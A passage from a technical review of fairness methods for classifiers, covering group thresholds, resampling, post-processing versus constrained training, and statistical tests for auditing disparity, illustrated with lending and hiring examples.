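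The curve must be steep for the stand-in to be close to the true gap. In the lending example, applying an ordinary sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), to the raw outputs gives averages of 0.66 and 0.51 for the two groups' repayers, so the stand-in is 0.15, half the true gap of 0.30. Multiplying the outputs by 10 first makes the curve almost a step and raises the stand-in to 0.30.

If every person's value on the curve is within γ of 0 or 1, the true gap can exceed the stand-in by only about γ. Khatti and colleagues' theorem gives the maximum excess as exactly γ, which is slightly too low. Suppose there are two groups of nine people. The model accepts one person in the first group, with a value of 0.9, and refuses the other eight, with values of 0. It refuses everyone in the second group, with values of 0.1. Both groups average 0.1, so the stand-in is 0, and γ is 0.1, but the true gap is 1/9, or about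 0.11. The correct upper limit on the true gap is (s + γ)/(1 − γ), where s is the stand-in. This is negligibly different from s + γ when γ is small.

Khatti and colleagues tested their method on the Adult data and on law school records, requiring a set ratio between the groups' acceptance rates. With an unscaled sigmoid, the trained models fell well short of that ratio. When they multiplied the outputs by 50, the achieved ratio closely matched the required one. They also compared this hard limit with a penalty, and on the law school data a stronger penalty did not always reduce the disparity. None of these experiments used equality of opportunity, but the method can be adapted to it simply by averaging over qualified people only.

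A solver for a non-convex problem may stop at a suboptimal solution. This is a small drawback for a neural network, because its training is already non-convex.

### Resampling the training data

Many methods that alter the training data try to remove any connection between group membership and the features or labels. This does not guarantee a fair classifier, because the bank applies the classifier to new applicants with unaltered features. Zeng and colleagues instead asked which training data would make an ordinary algorithm, with no fairness condition, produce the most accurate classifier within the tolerance.

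The bank changes only how many repayers and defaulters each group contains in the data. Let H be the threshold that the optimal rule assigns to a group. The bank multiplies the number of repayers in the group by 1 − H and the number of defaulters by H, then rescales the totals. In the new data, the odds that a person with original score r repays are r(1 − H) to (1 − r)H. These odds are better than even exactly when r is above H, so a model that accepts everyone who scores above one half in the new data applies the threshold H to the old scores.

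For a gap of 0.10 in the lending example, the bank can use t = 0.15, which gives thresholds of 0.71 for group A and 0.38 for group B. If it keeps each group at its original size, the training data change as follows:

| Group | Repayers before | Defaulters before | Repayers after | Defaulters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 350 | 309 | 541 |
| B | 500 | 650 | 634 | 516 |

In the new data, the repayment probability of group A's applicants at 0.75 falls to 0.55, so the model still accepts them. The probability for group B's applicants at 0.40 rises to 0.52, so the model now accepts them too. The new scores are no longer true repayment probabilities, so the bank should not use them for purposes such as setting interest rates.

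The bank does not know the right t in advance, so it resamples the data for one value, trains a model, measures the gap and tries another value. Zeng and colleagues keep as much of the previous sample as possible each time to reduce random variation. They also suggest adjusting t during training, which avoids training a complete model for every value.

Instead of resampling, the bank can weight the original records. The ratio of a repayer's weight to a defaulter's is (1 − H)/H, which equals 1 − t/p in group A and 1 + t/p in group B. The learner in the reductions game uses these same weights. With perfect knowledge of the population, all these methods therefore lead to the same classifier, and they differ only in how well they work with limited data and imperfect models.

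Zeng and colleagues tested resampling, weighting and group thresholds on simulated data with 10,000 training records and 5,000 test records. The results for resampling under equality of opportunity were:

| Tolerance | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with resampling | Average gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.0% | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 74.5% | 74.4% | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 75.3% | 75.2% | 0.201 |
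| 0.30 | 75.7% | 75.6% | 0.302 |

Weighting and thresholds gave almost identical figures. The simulation favored all three methods because the best classifier was linear, so the logistic regression they used could represent it exactly.

### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt argue that many earlier papers compared their methods unfairly with post-processing. Researchers usually applied post-processing with a tolerance of zero but let the rival method leave some disparity, which is easier. They also often used different underlying models for the two methods, so a rival could outperform post-processing because its model produced better scores, even if its way of reducing disparity was no better.

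The linear program addresses the first problem by letting post-processing use the same tolerance as the method it is compared with. To address the second, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing". They take the scores of a model trained under a fairness constraint and choose each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, with no fairness condition. The result shows how accurate the underlying scores are. They can then post-process the same scores to any tolerance.

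The experiments used five datasets from the 2018 American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, changes of address and employment. The groups were the four largest racial categories in the data, and a second set of experiments used only white and Black people. A sixth dataset came from a survey of medical expenditure. This made 11 settings, with 1,000 models in each.

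Cruz and Hardt trained their models with four standard algorithms: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They used each algorithm alone and in combination with up to five fairness methods. Two of these methods changed the data and three constrained the training, including both versions of the reductions approach. That gave 20 combinations, and they trained each with 50 random choices of settings.

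In each setting, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate, regardless of fairness. They then post-processed that model to every tolerance from zero up to its unconstrained disparity, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on held-out test data.

The single post-processed model matched or beat every other method at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals, and this held in all 11 settings. Of the other methods, exponentiated gradient and a constrained form of gradient boosting did best, but exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. The two methods that changed the data gave poor trade-offs.

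However, in the experiments with four groups, gradient boosting combined with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores on three of the five census datasets, and plain gradient boosting did so on the other two. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods find better scores partly because they use more computation. A bank could therefore include these methods among its candidates, choose the model with the most accurate scores and still use thresholds to meet the tolerance.

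The experiment tested equalized odds rather than equality of opportunity alone. The result probably holds for equality of opportunity too, since group thresholds are also optimal for it when the scores are accurate. The experiment covered only tabular data and five fairness methods, chosen partly because usable code existed. A lender that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions cannot use the winning method.

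Later evidence is mixed. *OxonFair* cites research in which leading constrained-training methods did not significantly improve on training that ignored fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies Fairlearn's thresholds for equalized odds in eight evaluations across different domains and finds that they sometimes help and sometimes harm.

### A case where post-processing fails

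Woodworth and colleagues constructed a population in which post-processing gives a useless classifier although an accurate and fair one exists. In one version, a bank knows which of two groups, E or F, each of 2,000 loan applicants belongs to and whether each has a good credit record. Group membership matches the label for 95% of applicants, and the credit record matches it for 90%.

| Group | Credit record | Applicants | Would repay | Score |
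|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Good | 860 | 855 | 0.99 |
| E | Poor | 140 | 95 | 0.68 |
| F | Good | 140 | 45 | 0.32 |
| F | Poor | 860 | 5 | 0.01 |

The most accurate classifier accepts everyone in group E and nobody in group F. It is right 95% of the time, and its true positive rate is 1 in group E and 0 in group F. Suppose the bank keeps only these decisions and then tries to equalize the true positive rates. Everyone in a group has the same decision, so the bank can only accept a random share of each group. Equal true positive rates require the same share in both, and accuracy is then 50% whatever the share. The bank could instead have accepted everyone with a good credit record, with an accuracy of 90% and a true positive rate of 0.90 in both groups.

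A tolerance hardly helps when correcting the decisions. With a permitted gap of 0.10, this method has an accuracy of 54.5%, while the best classifier reaches 92.5%. The best classifier accepts everyone in group E and the people in group F with good records.

This failure happens because the bank discarded the scores. With the four scores in the table, it could set group E's threshold between 0.68 and 0.99 and group F's between 0.01 and 0.32, and it would then accept exactly the people with good records. But Woodworth and colleagues showed that keeping the scores is not always enough. If the bank limits itself to a model that uses only one input, the most accurate input is group membership. Everyone in group E then has a score of 0.95 and everyone in group F has a score of 0.05, so no threshold can separate people with good records from the others in their group.

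Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, fairness has to be built into training. They propose training with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data and using the other half to correct the remaining disparity. Cruz and Hardt reply that such cases did not arise in their real datasets, perhaps because methods like gradient boosting produce scores close to the true probabilities. Both positions are consistent with the theory, which guarantees good results from post-processing only when the scores are nearly right. A bank can check for the problem by drawing each group's ROC curve. If one curve is close to the diagonal, the model can barely distinguish that group's repayers from its defaulters, and no choice of thresholds will fix this.

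### Changing the tolerance after training

A bank may want a different tolerance later, for instance because a regulator has issued new guidance. With post-processing, it only has to recalculate the thresholds. Constrained training normally requires a new model for each tolerance, though some recent methods try to avoid this.

*You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains one model whose weights can move along a line, with high accuracy at one end and high fairness at the other. The user picks a position on the line when making predictions. Covering 100 levels of the trade-off on one census dataset took 3.53 seconds, compared with 425 seconds to train 100 separate models. A bank with a tolerance of 0.05 would still have to measure the gap at different positions, because choosing a position does not set a limit on the gap.

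Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, keep group-specific thresholds but train the model to suit them. They start from the classifier with no gap and examine how much accuracy each increase in the tolerance recovers. The classifier first restores the unconstrained decisions for people nearest the zero-gap threshold, and these changes recover the most accuracy per person.

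Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model's internal representation of the features so that more of the people affected by the constraint have scores near that threshold, while keeping its predictions accurate. A small tolerance then recovers more of the lost accuracy. The bank can still change the tolerance by moving the thresholds, which takes far less computation than retraining.

They tested the method for demographic parity on two image datasets and two tabular ones, with ten tolerances each. They summarized the results by the area that a trade-off curve covers, where larger is better. The new method beat the group thresholds of Zeng and colleagues on all four datasets. The area rose from 0.73 to 0.82 on CelebA, but only from 0.79 to 0.80 on Adult, a gain well within the variation between runs. The new method also had a larger area in five of eight comparisons with two methods that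 require retraining. They did not test it for equality of opportunity, although the theory covers that too.

The large gain on CelebA suggests that plain post-processing may not work as well on images as it did on census data, since a standard model's scores may be further from the true probabilities on images. The tabular results are also inconclusive, since the area on COMPAS, a small set of criminal justice records, rose from 0.76 to 0.82 but varied a lot between runs.

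## Testing whether a classifier is within the tolerance

The bank can measure the gap only on a sample of people whose labels and groups it knows, but the criterion limits the gap among all applicants. The two gaps differ by chance. A sample can show that the gap among all applicants is probably below 0.05, or probably above it, but not that it is exactly zero.

Woodworth and colleagues used a sample of two qualified people in one group and three in the other to explain why exact equality is often unattainable. The same sample also shows why nobody can verify exact equality. Suppose a classifier accepts exactly half of the qualified people in both populations. The measured rates match only if it accepts all five people in the sample or none of them, which happens in one sample out of 16. In the other 15, an auditor sees a gap that does not exist in the population.

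More data shrinks the chance gaps between the groups' measured true positive rates but does not make an exact match more likely. With 500 qualified people per group and an underlying rate of 0.80 in both, the measured rates are identical in only about 3% of samples. An exact match is also weak evidence that the underlying rates are equal, because a classifier with an underlying gap of 0.001 produces one almost as often.

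### A test and the sample it needs

Woodworth and colleagues proposed a test that fails a classifier if its measured gap exceeds half the tolerance. They proved that the test is reliable if

n > 16 ln(32/β) / (δ² × P_min).

Here n is the number of people in the sample, qualified or not, δ is the tolerance, and P_min is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and label. With a sample this large, the test has a probability of at least 1 − β of passing a classifier with exactly equal rates, and at least the same probability of failing one with a gap of δ or more. The result is for equalized odds, so there are four combinations of group and label, and the measured gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

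For a tolerance of 0.05, a β of 0.05 and a rarest combination that makes up 5% of the population, the formula requires about 827,000 people. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, and halving the rarest combination's share doubles it.

The number is so large because the guarantee has to hold for every classifier and every population, and the inequalities behind it are loose. Auditors normally use an approximation instead. If a group has m qualified people in the sample and a true positive rate of T, the standard error of its measured rate is √(T(1 − T)/m). The standard error of the difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 500 qualified people per group and rates of 0.80, it is 0.025, and a 95% interval extends about 0.05 on either side of the measured difference.

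By this approximation, about 1,970 qualified people per group are enough to keep chance differences below 0.025 (half the tolerance) 95% of the time. If each group's qualified members are 5% of the population, the sample needs about 39,000 people, a twentieth of the guaranteed figure. The approximation is poor when a group has few qualified members or its rate is close to 0 or 1, but otherwise it is better for planning an audit.

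The test's guarantee covers only classifiers with no gap and classifiers with a gap of at least δ. A classifier with a true gap of 0.04 meets a tolerance of 0.05 but will usually fail the test, because 0.04 is above the cutoff of 0.025. A larger sample makes this failure more likely.

### Why the measured gap is too large on average

Suppose both groups have a true rate of 0.80 and the bank measures each on 500 qualified people. Each group will have the higher measured rate about half the time, so the signed difference averages zero. But the gap is the absolute difference, so positive and negative differences don't cancel. The measured gap averages about 0.02, which is two fifths of a tolerance of 0.05, even though the true gap is zero.

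This bias almost disappears when the true gap is large, so a bank comparing two models can underestimate how much the gap has grown. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with 500 qualified people in one group and 2,000 in the other. The old model accepts 50% of the qualified people in each group, and the updated model accepts 50% in one group and 55% in the other. Sampling inflates the old model's gap by 1.99 percentage points on average and the new model's by only 0.04. The measured increase therefore averages about 3 points, although the true increase is 5.

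Averaging the comparison over ten periods narrows the interval without moving its center. In 2,000 simulated audits of this kind, Ceross and Zhu used a standard bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Its 95% intervals contained the true increase in only 12% of the audits. Still, 58% of the audits correctly concluded that the gap had grown by more than half a point, and none reached a wrong conclusion. This is possible because an interval can miss the exact value and still lie on the correct side of zero.

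They also warn against choosing a method because it gives the most definite answers. In another set of 2,000 audits, they used a different method to draw intervals of the same widths from the same resamples. Correct conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that the update had reduced the gap by more than half a point.

The bias gets worse with more groups, because the gap is then the highest measured rate minus the lowest. If ten groups each have 500 qualified people and a true rate of 0.80, the measured gap averages about 0.055. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated six summary measures of disparity across groups, most already in use, and found that all six overstated the disparity.

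Their correction uses the variance of the groups' rates because the variance's bias has a simple formula. They subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance and replace a negative result with zero. For two groups, this amounts to subtracting the squared standard error of the difference from the squared gap. A measured gap of 0.05 with 500 qualified people per group becomes √(0.0025 − 0.00064), or about 0.043.

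Bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups' rates need a second correction. The measured rates already contain chance variation, and resampling from them adds about as much again, so Lum and colleagues subtract it twice. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people with identical true rates, so the true variance was zero. The 95% intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time with both corrections, and never with one or none. When the true rates differed widely, the intervals contained the true variance 95% of the time with both corrections, 68% with one and 15% with none.

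For a classifier trained on the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, while the doubly corrected intervals included zero. This does not show that the rates are equal, because some of the groups are tiny and the data are compatible with both no difference and a substantial one.

An auditor with only two groups can avoid the bias more simply by keeping the sign of the difference and comparing its interval with −δ and δ.

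### Showing a violation and showing compliance

A statistical test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only on strong evidence. Tests of the gap use one of three null hypotheses, and a bank can get quite different results from the same data depending on which one it chooses.

Many tests, including the test of equal opportunity in *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026), assume that the rates are exactly equal unless the data show otherwise. A bank can pass such a test by having little data, and will fail it over a trivial gap if it has a great deal.

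An auditor who wants to prove a violation starts from the null hypothesis that the gap is within the tolerance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests this hypothesis for disparities in either direction. A bank that wants to prove compliance has to start from the null hypothesis that the gap is at least δ, which is called equivalence testing. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence testing for audits of insurance prices because it puts the burden of proof on the firm. At a 5% error rate, the bank passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and δ.

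Suppose a bank measures true positive rates of 0.82 and 0.79, and the tolerance is 0.05. The conclusions depend on how many qualified people it has:

| Qualified people per group | 90% interval for the difference | Rejects exact equality (5% level) | Shows a gap above 0.05 | Shows a gap below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.011 to 0.071 | No | No | No |
| 1,500 | 0.006 to 0.054 | Yes | No | No |
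| 5,000 | 0.017 to 0.043 | Yes | No | Yes |

A bank with data on 500 people per group could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant gap and no violation, but this would be almost no evidence that its classifier is within the tolerance. If it had 5,000 per group, it would have good evidence that the classifier is within the tolerance, even though the same data would reject exact equality.

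With 500 qualified people per group and true positive rates near 0.80, the bank can prove compliance only if the measured gap is at most 0.008, and an auditor can prove a violation only if it exceeds about 0.092. Gaps between those values are inconclusive. A classifier with no true gap would pass the equivalence test only about a quarter of the time, and one with a true gap of 0.08 would avoid a finding of violation about two times in three. The bank needs a larger sample to certify a classifier whose true gap is closer to the tolerance. For a 90% chance of passing, it needs about 1,400 qualified people per group if the true gap is zero and about 6,900 if it is 0.03.

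Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop tests of whether a disparity in a direction chosen in advance exceeds the tolerance. Their main test uses empirical likelihood, which measures how much one must reweight the people in the sample to fit a given disparity. The test compares the best fit within the tolerance with the best fit overall. In large samples, it wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance, and almost never when it is clearly below. The test also gives a lower bound on the disparity, which can serve as a certificate of a violation. For example, if the tolerance is 0.05, a lower bound of 0.07 shows that the disparity exceeds the tolerance by at least 0.02.

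These tests compare a group's rate with a benchmark that the auditor knows almost exactly. They do not suit a comparison between two groups of 500, because both rates are equally uncertain. Treating one rate as known would make the interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

Tang and colleagues also propose more sensitive tests for early warnings, where missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm. With the settings in their simulations, the most sensitive test flags 12.6% of classifiers exactly at the tolerance and 5% of those well inside it. The 5% comes from comparing two random halves of the same group, and that comparison provides no information about the disparity. An auditor willing to accept a 12.6% false alarm rate at the tolerance would do better with an ordinary one-sided test at that level. For a disparity one standard error above the tolerance, the ordinary test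 would raise an alarm 44% of the time, compared with 38% for the most sensitive of the proposed tests.

### Building in a safety margin

A bank that caps the measured gap at δ during training will often exceed δ in the population. The most accurate classifier under this cap usually has a measured gap right at δ, so the true gap is about equally likely to be above or below it. More data makes the violations smaller, but Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) proved in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that the chance of a violation approaches one half as the sample grows.

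The obvious remedy is a margin. The bank requires

measured gap + z × standard error ≤ δ,

where z is 1.645 for a 95% chance of compliance. Suppose its records are the 2,000 borrowers of the lending example, with 500 repayers per group. To keep the true gap below 0.05, it has to keep the measured gap to about 0.008, the same figure as in the equivalence test. Its best accuracy falls from 71.67% to 70.97%. With 20,000 borrowers, the limit on the measured gap rises to 0.037, and the margin lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

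This margin is hard to use in training because the standard error changes with the classifier, and adding the margin generally makes the constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold under the least favorable reweighting of the training data within a fixed distance of the original weights. This gives approximately the same margin in a form that standard training algorithms can handle.

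Tests on the Adult data used demographic parity with tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05. Ordinary constrained training violated the tolerance on test data about half the time, while a method that targets a specified probability of compliance met it about as often as specified. Raising that probability to 95% increased the error rate by about 2%. The theory behind the method assumes a single best classifier and a constraint that binds. It also shows that a classifier is less likely to meet several constraints at once than to meet each one separately. For example, two independent constraints that each hold with 95% probability hold together about 90% of the time.

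Another approach sets the thresholds on held-out data. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, consider a lender that wants to cap its false positive rate as well as the gap, and to refuse as few repayers as possible within those limits. Both caps have to hold in the population with high probability. Their simpler algorithm works as follows:

1. The bank trains a score on half of its data.
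2. It ranks the scores of the held-out defaulters in each group and picks a threshold high enough that the group's false positive rate is very probably below the cap. With 100 defaulters and a cap of 0.10, it sets the threshold at the 96th lowest score, so only four of them pass. The true rate then exceeds 0.10 with a probability of about 2%.
3. It considers only thresholds above these, taken from the scores of held-out repayers. For each pair of thresholds, it estimates the probability that the gap exceeds the tolerance and discards the pair if that probability is too high.
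4. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one that refuses the fewest held-out repayers.

The second step works for any score and any distribution. With a cap of 0.10 and 95% confidence, it needs only 29 defaulters per group. The third step relies on an approximation that becomes more accurate with more data.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the two caps with a population in which the score is much more precise for group a than for group b. Capping only the false positive rate, at 0.10, gives a single threshold for both groups and a gap of 0.241 between their true positive rates. Adding a tolerance of 0.10 reduces the gap to 0.10 but raises the share of repayers refused from 19.5% to 26.2%. Group a's true positive rate drops from 0.93 to 0.79, while group b's rises by less than 0.01 because the cap on false positives leaves the lender little room to accept more people from group b.

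Woodworth and colleagues proved that training a model on half the data and correcting its decisions on the other half leaves a gap of at most a constant times √(ln(1/β)/(n × P_min)), however complex the model is. The correction sets only four probabilities, so it can't fit much noise. Without it, the gap can grow with the model's complexity. Making a classifier approximately fair therefore takes no more data than checking whether it is, up to a constant factor.

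### Wrong or missing group labels

Random errors in group membership make a classifier look fairer than it is, because they mix the groups together. Suppose the bank uses the unconstrained optimum, with true positive rates of 0.90 and 0.60, and records the wrong group for a random 10% of the repayers in each. The repayers listed as group A then have a true positive rate of 0.87 and those listed as group B a rate of 0.63, so the measured gap is 0.24 instead of 0.30. With 20% errors it would be 0.18, and with 50% it would be zero. Under 10% errors, a classifier with a true gap of 0.06 would appear to meet a tolerance of 0.05. A larger sample does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the reduced gap.

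If the bank uses these labels to correct the gap, it corrects too little. Suppose it randomly refuses some of the group A applicants it would have accepted, until the measured rates are equal. If it knows each new applicant's true group, the true rates will be about 0.65 and 0.60.

The bank has still made the classifier fairer, and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) proves when this is certain. Suppose the bank calculates the correction from faulty group records but knows each person's true group when it decides. Post-processing for equalized odds then never widens either gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same label and true group, errors in the recorded group must be unrelated to the classifier's decision. Second, the shares of the two groups that are recorded wrongly must add up to no more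 than one. The paper also gives examples in which breaking either condition widens a gap.

The first condition is more likely to fail, because lenders often infer group membership from names or addresses, and an address may also affect the score. In the lending example, the bank refuses 200 of group B's 500 repayers. If its records wrongly place 100 of those 200 in group A, both measured rates are 0.75 and the gap of 0.30 disappears. If the records instead wrongly place 100 of the 300 accepted repayers in group A, the measured rates are 0.92 for group A and 0.50 for group B, and the gap appears to be 0.42.

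A lender with no group labels can estimate the probability that each person belongs to each group and count people fractionally. Someone with a 70% probability of being in group B counts as 0.7 of a person there and 0.3 in group A. These weighted estimates are biased when the probabilities are inaccurate. An earlier formula for this bias covered only average outcomes and selection rates. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) extends it to measures such as false negative rates and gives two parameters that an auditor can vary to find a plausible range for the bias. If that range is wider than the tolerance, the lender needs better group data before it can draw a conclusion.

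### Many small groups

An audit that combines attributes, such as race, sex and age, soon reaches groups with only a few qualified members. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates "resolution limits" for demographic parity, below which a group is too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. If a classifier refuses half the population, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals for the disparity to be significant. If it refuses 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused.

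The limits are stricter for equality of opportunity, because the comparison includes only qualified members. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of qualified people outside a group that has ten qualified members. It would have to refuse five of those ten, a measured gap of 0.30, for the gap to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

For larger groups, Ferrara and colleagues use the normal approximation. When any of the relevant counts is below 30, they switch to a Bayesian interval, which is more trustworthy for small groups. It starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. But their null hypothesis is exact equality, so the test usually finds no violation when a small group has a large gap, and finds one when a very large group has a negligible gap.

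Showing that a classifier is within the tolerance requires even more people. If a group's true positive rate is about 0.80, the group needs at least 174 qualified members to pass an equivalence test at a tolerance of 0.05, even if the measured gap is zero and the auditor knows the other group's rate exactly. An auditor can merge small groups to reach this minimum, but merging can hide a gap between them.

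Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 40 groups are all exactly at the tolerance, testing each one for a violation at the 5% level flags two on average. Tang and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. For 40 groups and a limit of 5%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05/40 times its rank. The auditor then flags the group with that p-value and every group before it. Their proof requires groups that do not overlap, so it doesn't cover an audit that tests women, Black applicants and Black women separately.

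A bank that wants to prove compliance for every group does not need this correction, because it has to pass every test. If even one group has too few qualified members, the bank cannot prove compliance for every group.

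## When the labels themselves are biased

Equality of opportunity treats everyone labeled positive in the data as qualified. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many fairness measures implicitly assume these labels are accurate, and that papers often note the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

Labels may mark qualified members of one group as unqualified, for example because a manager underrates them. Labels may also exist only for the people an organization accepted. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

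### Wrong labels that hide a gap

Suppose an employer tests a hiring classifier on its current staff, using managers' ratings as labels. Groups A and B each contain 100 good workers. The classifier accepts 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B, so the true gap is 0.20. The managers rate group A correctly but wrongly rate 25 of group B's good workers as poor. The measured gap depends on which 25 they underrate:

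| Good workers in group B whom managers rate as poor | Measured rate in group B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of the 40 the classifier rejects | 60/75 = 0.80 | 0 |
| 15 of the 60 it accepts and 10 of the 40 it rejects | 45/75 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 25 of the 60 it accepts | 35/75 = 0.47 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the classifier seems to satisfy equality of opportunity exactly. This could happen if the managers and the classifier both undervalue the same people, such as those who speak hesitantly. In the middle row, the managers' errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. The measured gap is correct there, even though a quarter of group B's good workers have the wrong label.

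### How the constraint can undo the bias

Blum and Stangl (2019) used this property of random errors in *Recovering from Biased Data* to prove that, under certain kinds of bias, the classifier that is most accurate on the biased data among those with equal true positive rates is also the most accurate on the true labels.

Suppose the employer trains a classifier on 1,000 past applicants, and the people who labeled them missed half of group B's qualified members at random:

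| Group | Résumé | Applicants | Truly qualified | Labeled qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| A | Weak | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| B | Strong | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| B | Weak | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The best rule accepts everyone with a strong résumé and is correct for 80% of applicants. But only 40 of the 100 strong résumés in group B are labeled positive, so ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects all of group B. Its accuracy is 79% on the recorded labels and 74% on the true ones.

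Now suppose the employer requires equal true positive rates on the recorded labels. The best rule meets this requirement, with rates of 320/400 and 40/50, and no other rule that meets it has a higher recorded accuracy. The constraint lowers recorded accuracy by two percentage points, to 77%, but raises true accuracy by six points.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The best classifier accepts the same share of both groups. It has the same error rate e in both, below one half, and is equally likely to be wrong about anyone. The two groups therefore have equal base rates.
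- The data on group A are correct.
- In group B, qualified people may be missing or mislabeled as unqualified, and unqualified people may be missing. The chance of this does not depend on a person's features.
- The classifier can use group membership, or can infer it from the features.
- The data are unlimited, and the constraint is exact equality.

The proof has four steps, which the example illustrates:

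1. The best classifier satisfies the constraint on the biased data. The bias removes or mislabels the same share of group B's qualified people whether or not the classifier accepts them, so the measured rate stays the same.
2. Consider a rival that rejects some strong résumés and accepts some weak ones in the same group. The employer can improve it by accepting one more strong résumé and rejecting four more weak ones. A strong résumé is four times as likely to belong to a qualified person, so the true positive rate does not change. Even in group B, the number of correct decisions on the recorded labels rises by three on average. The best fair classifier therefore errs in only one direction within each group.
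3. Equal rates then force it to err in the same direction and to the same extent in both groups. Its recorded error changes in proportion to that extent, so the optimum is at one of the extremes: the best classifier, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone.
4. On the recorded labels, the best classifier is 77% accurate, rejecting everyone is 55% accurate and accepting everyone is 45% accurate.

Only the last step depends on the amount of bias. Let b be group B's share of the population, k₁ and k₀ the shares of its qualified and unqualified members who remain in the data, and v the share of the remaining qualified members who are mislabeled. The best classifier beats rejecting everyone if

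(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e)k₁(1 − 2v) − ek₀] > 0,

and it beats accepting everyone if

(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e)k₀ − ek₁(1 − 2v)] > 0.

The first term in each line comes from group A, whose correct labels make rejecting or accepting everyone unattractive. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third, both conditions hold however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labeled qualified people remain. The conditions can fail if group B is larger. For example, if half the applicants came from group B and the labels missed 80% of its qualified members, rejecting everyone would be 70% accurate on the recorded labels, while the best classifier would be only 68% accurate.

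In the example, equalized odds would rule out the best classifier. That classifier's actual false positive rate is 0.20 in both groups, but on the recorded labels it is 0.40 in group B, because 40 of the qualified people it accepts are recorded as unqualified. Blum and Stangl show that equalized odds does work if qualified members of group B are missing from the data and nobody is mislabeled.

Another remedy is to give group B's positive labels more weight until they make up the same share as in group A. In the example, a weight of three is enough. Blum and Stangl prove that this corrects mislabeling, but it can fail when the bias also removes people from the data. If a quarter of group B is qualified, but half of those people are labeled negative and two thirds of the unqualified are missing, then positive labels still make up a quarter of the group's data, and the method makes no correction.

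Equal base rates are the most questionable assumption. Blum and Stangl defend it for cases such as offenses that two groups commit at similar rates, even though police arrest one group far more often. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues more cautiously that because arrest data are racially biased, a fairness adjustment to rearrest predictions that looks inaccurate should at least move them in the direction of actual offending.

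The theorem also assumes that the best classifier already satisfies equality of opportunity on the true labels, so a bank cannot use it to determine whether its gap comes from biased labels. If the labels in the lending example are correct, the loss of accuracy there is real.

### A proof with group thresholds

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, reach the same conditions by a different route, using the fact that the most accurate fair classifier has one threshold per group. If r is the true score of someone in group B, the score in the biased data is

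(1 − v)r / [r + (k₀/k₁)(1 − r)].

This always rises with r, so a threshold on the biased score is also a threshold on the true score. In the hiring example, the biased score is half the true one. True scores are 0.80 for strong résumés and 0.20 for weak ones, so any pair of true-score thresholds between those values gives the best classifier. At a trade-off rate of t = 0.10 per unit of gap closed, the earlier formula gives thresholds of 0.57 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Group B's threshold corresponds to a true score of 0.50, so both thresholds fall between 0.20 and 0.80.

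In general, the empty range runs from e to 1 − e. Sharma and Deshpande prove that a t that puts both thresholds inside it exists if and only if Blum and Stangl's two conditions hold. The same conditions rule out any t that puts both thresholds below the range or both above it. In every remaining case, the thresholds are too far apart, and the group with the lower threshold has a higher true positive rate, which violates the constraint.

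This proof requires only that nobody scores in the middle, so scores can take more than two values. Sharma and Deshpande therefore let the best classifier's chance of error vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half. They assume equal base rates and infer that the best classifier has equal true positive rates, but this does not follow. Suppose it accepts half of each group, and its error rate among both the people it accepts and the people it rejects is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Both base rates are then 50%, but the true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.80. The theorem needs equal true positive rates as a separate assumption.

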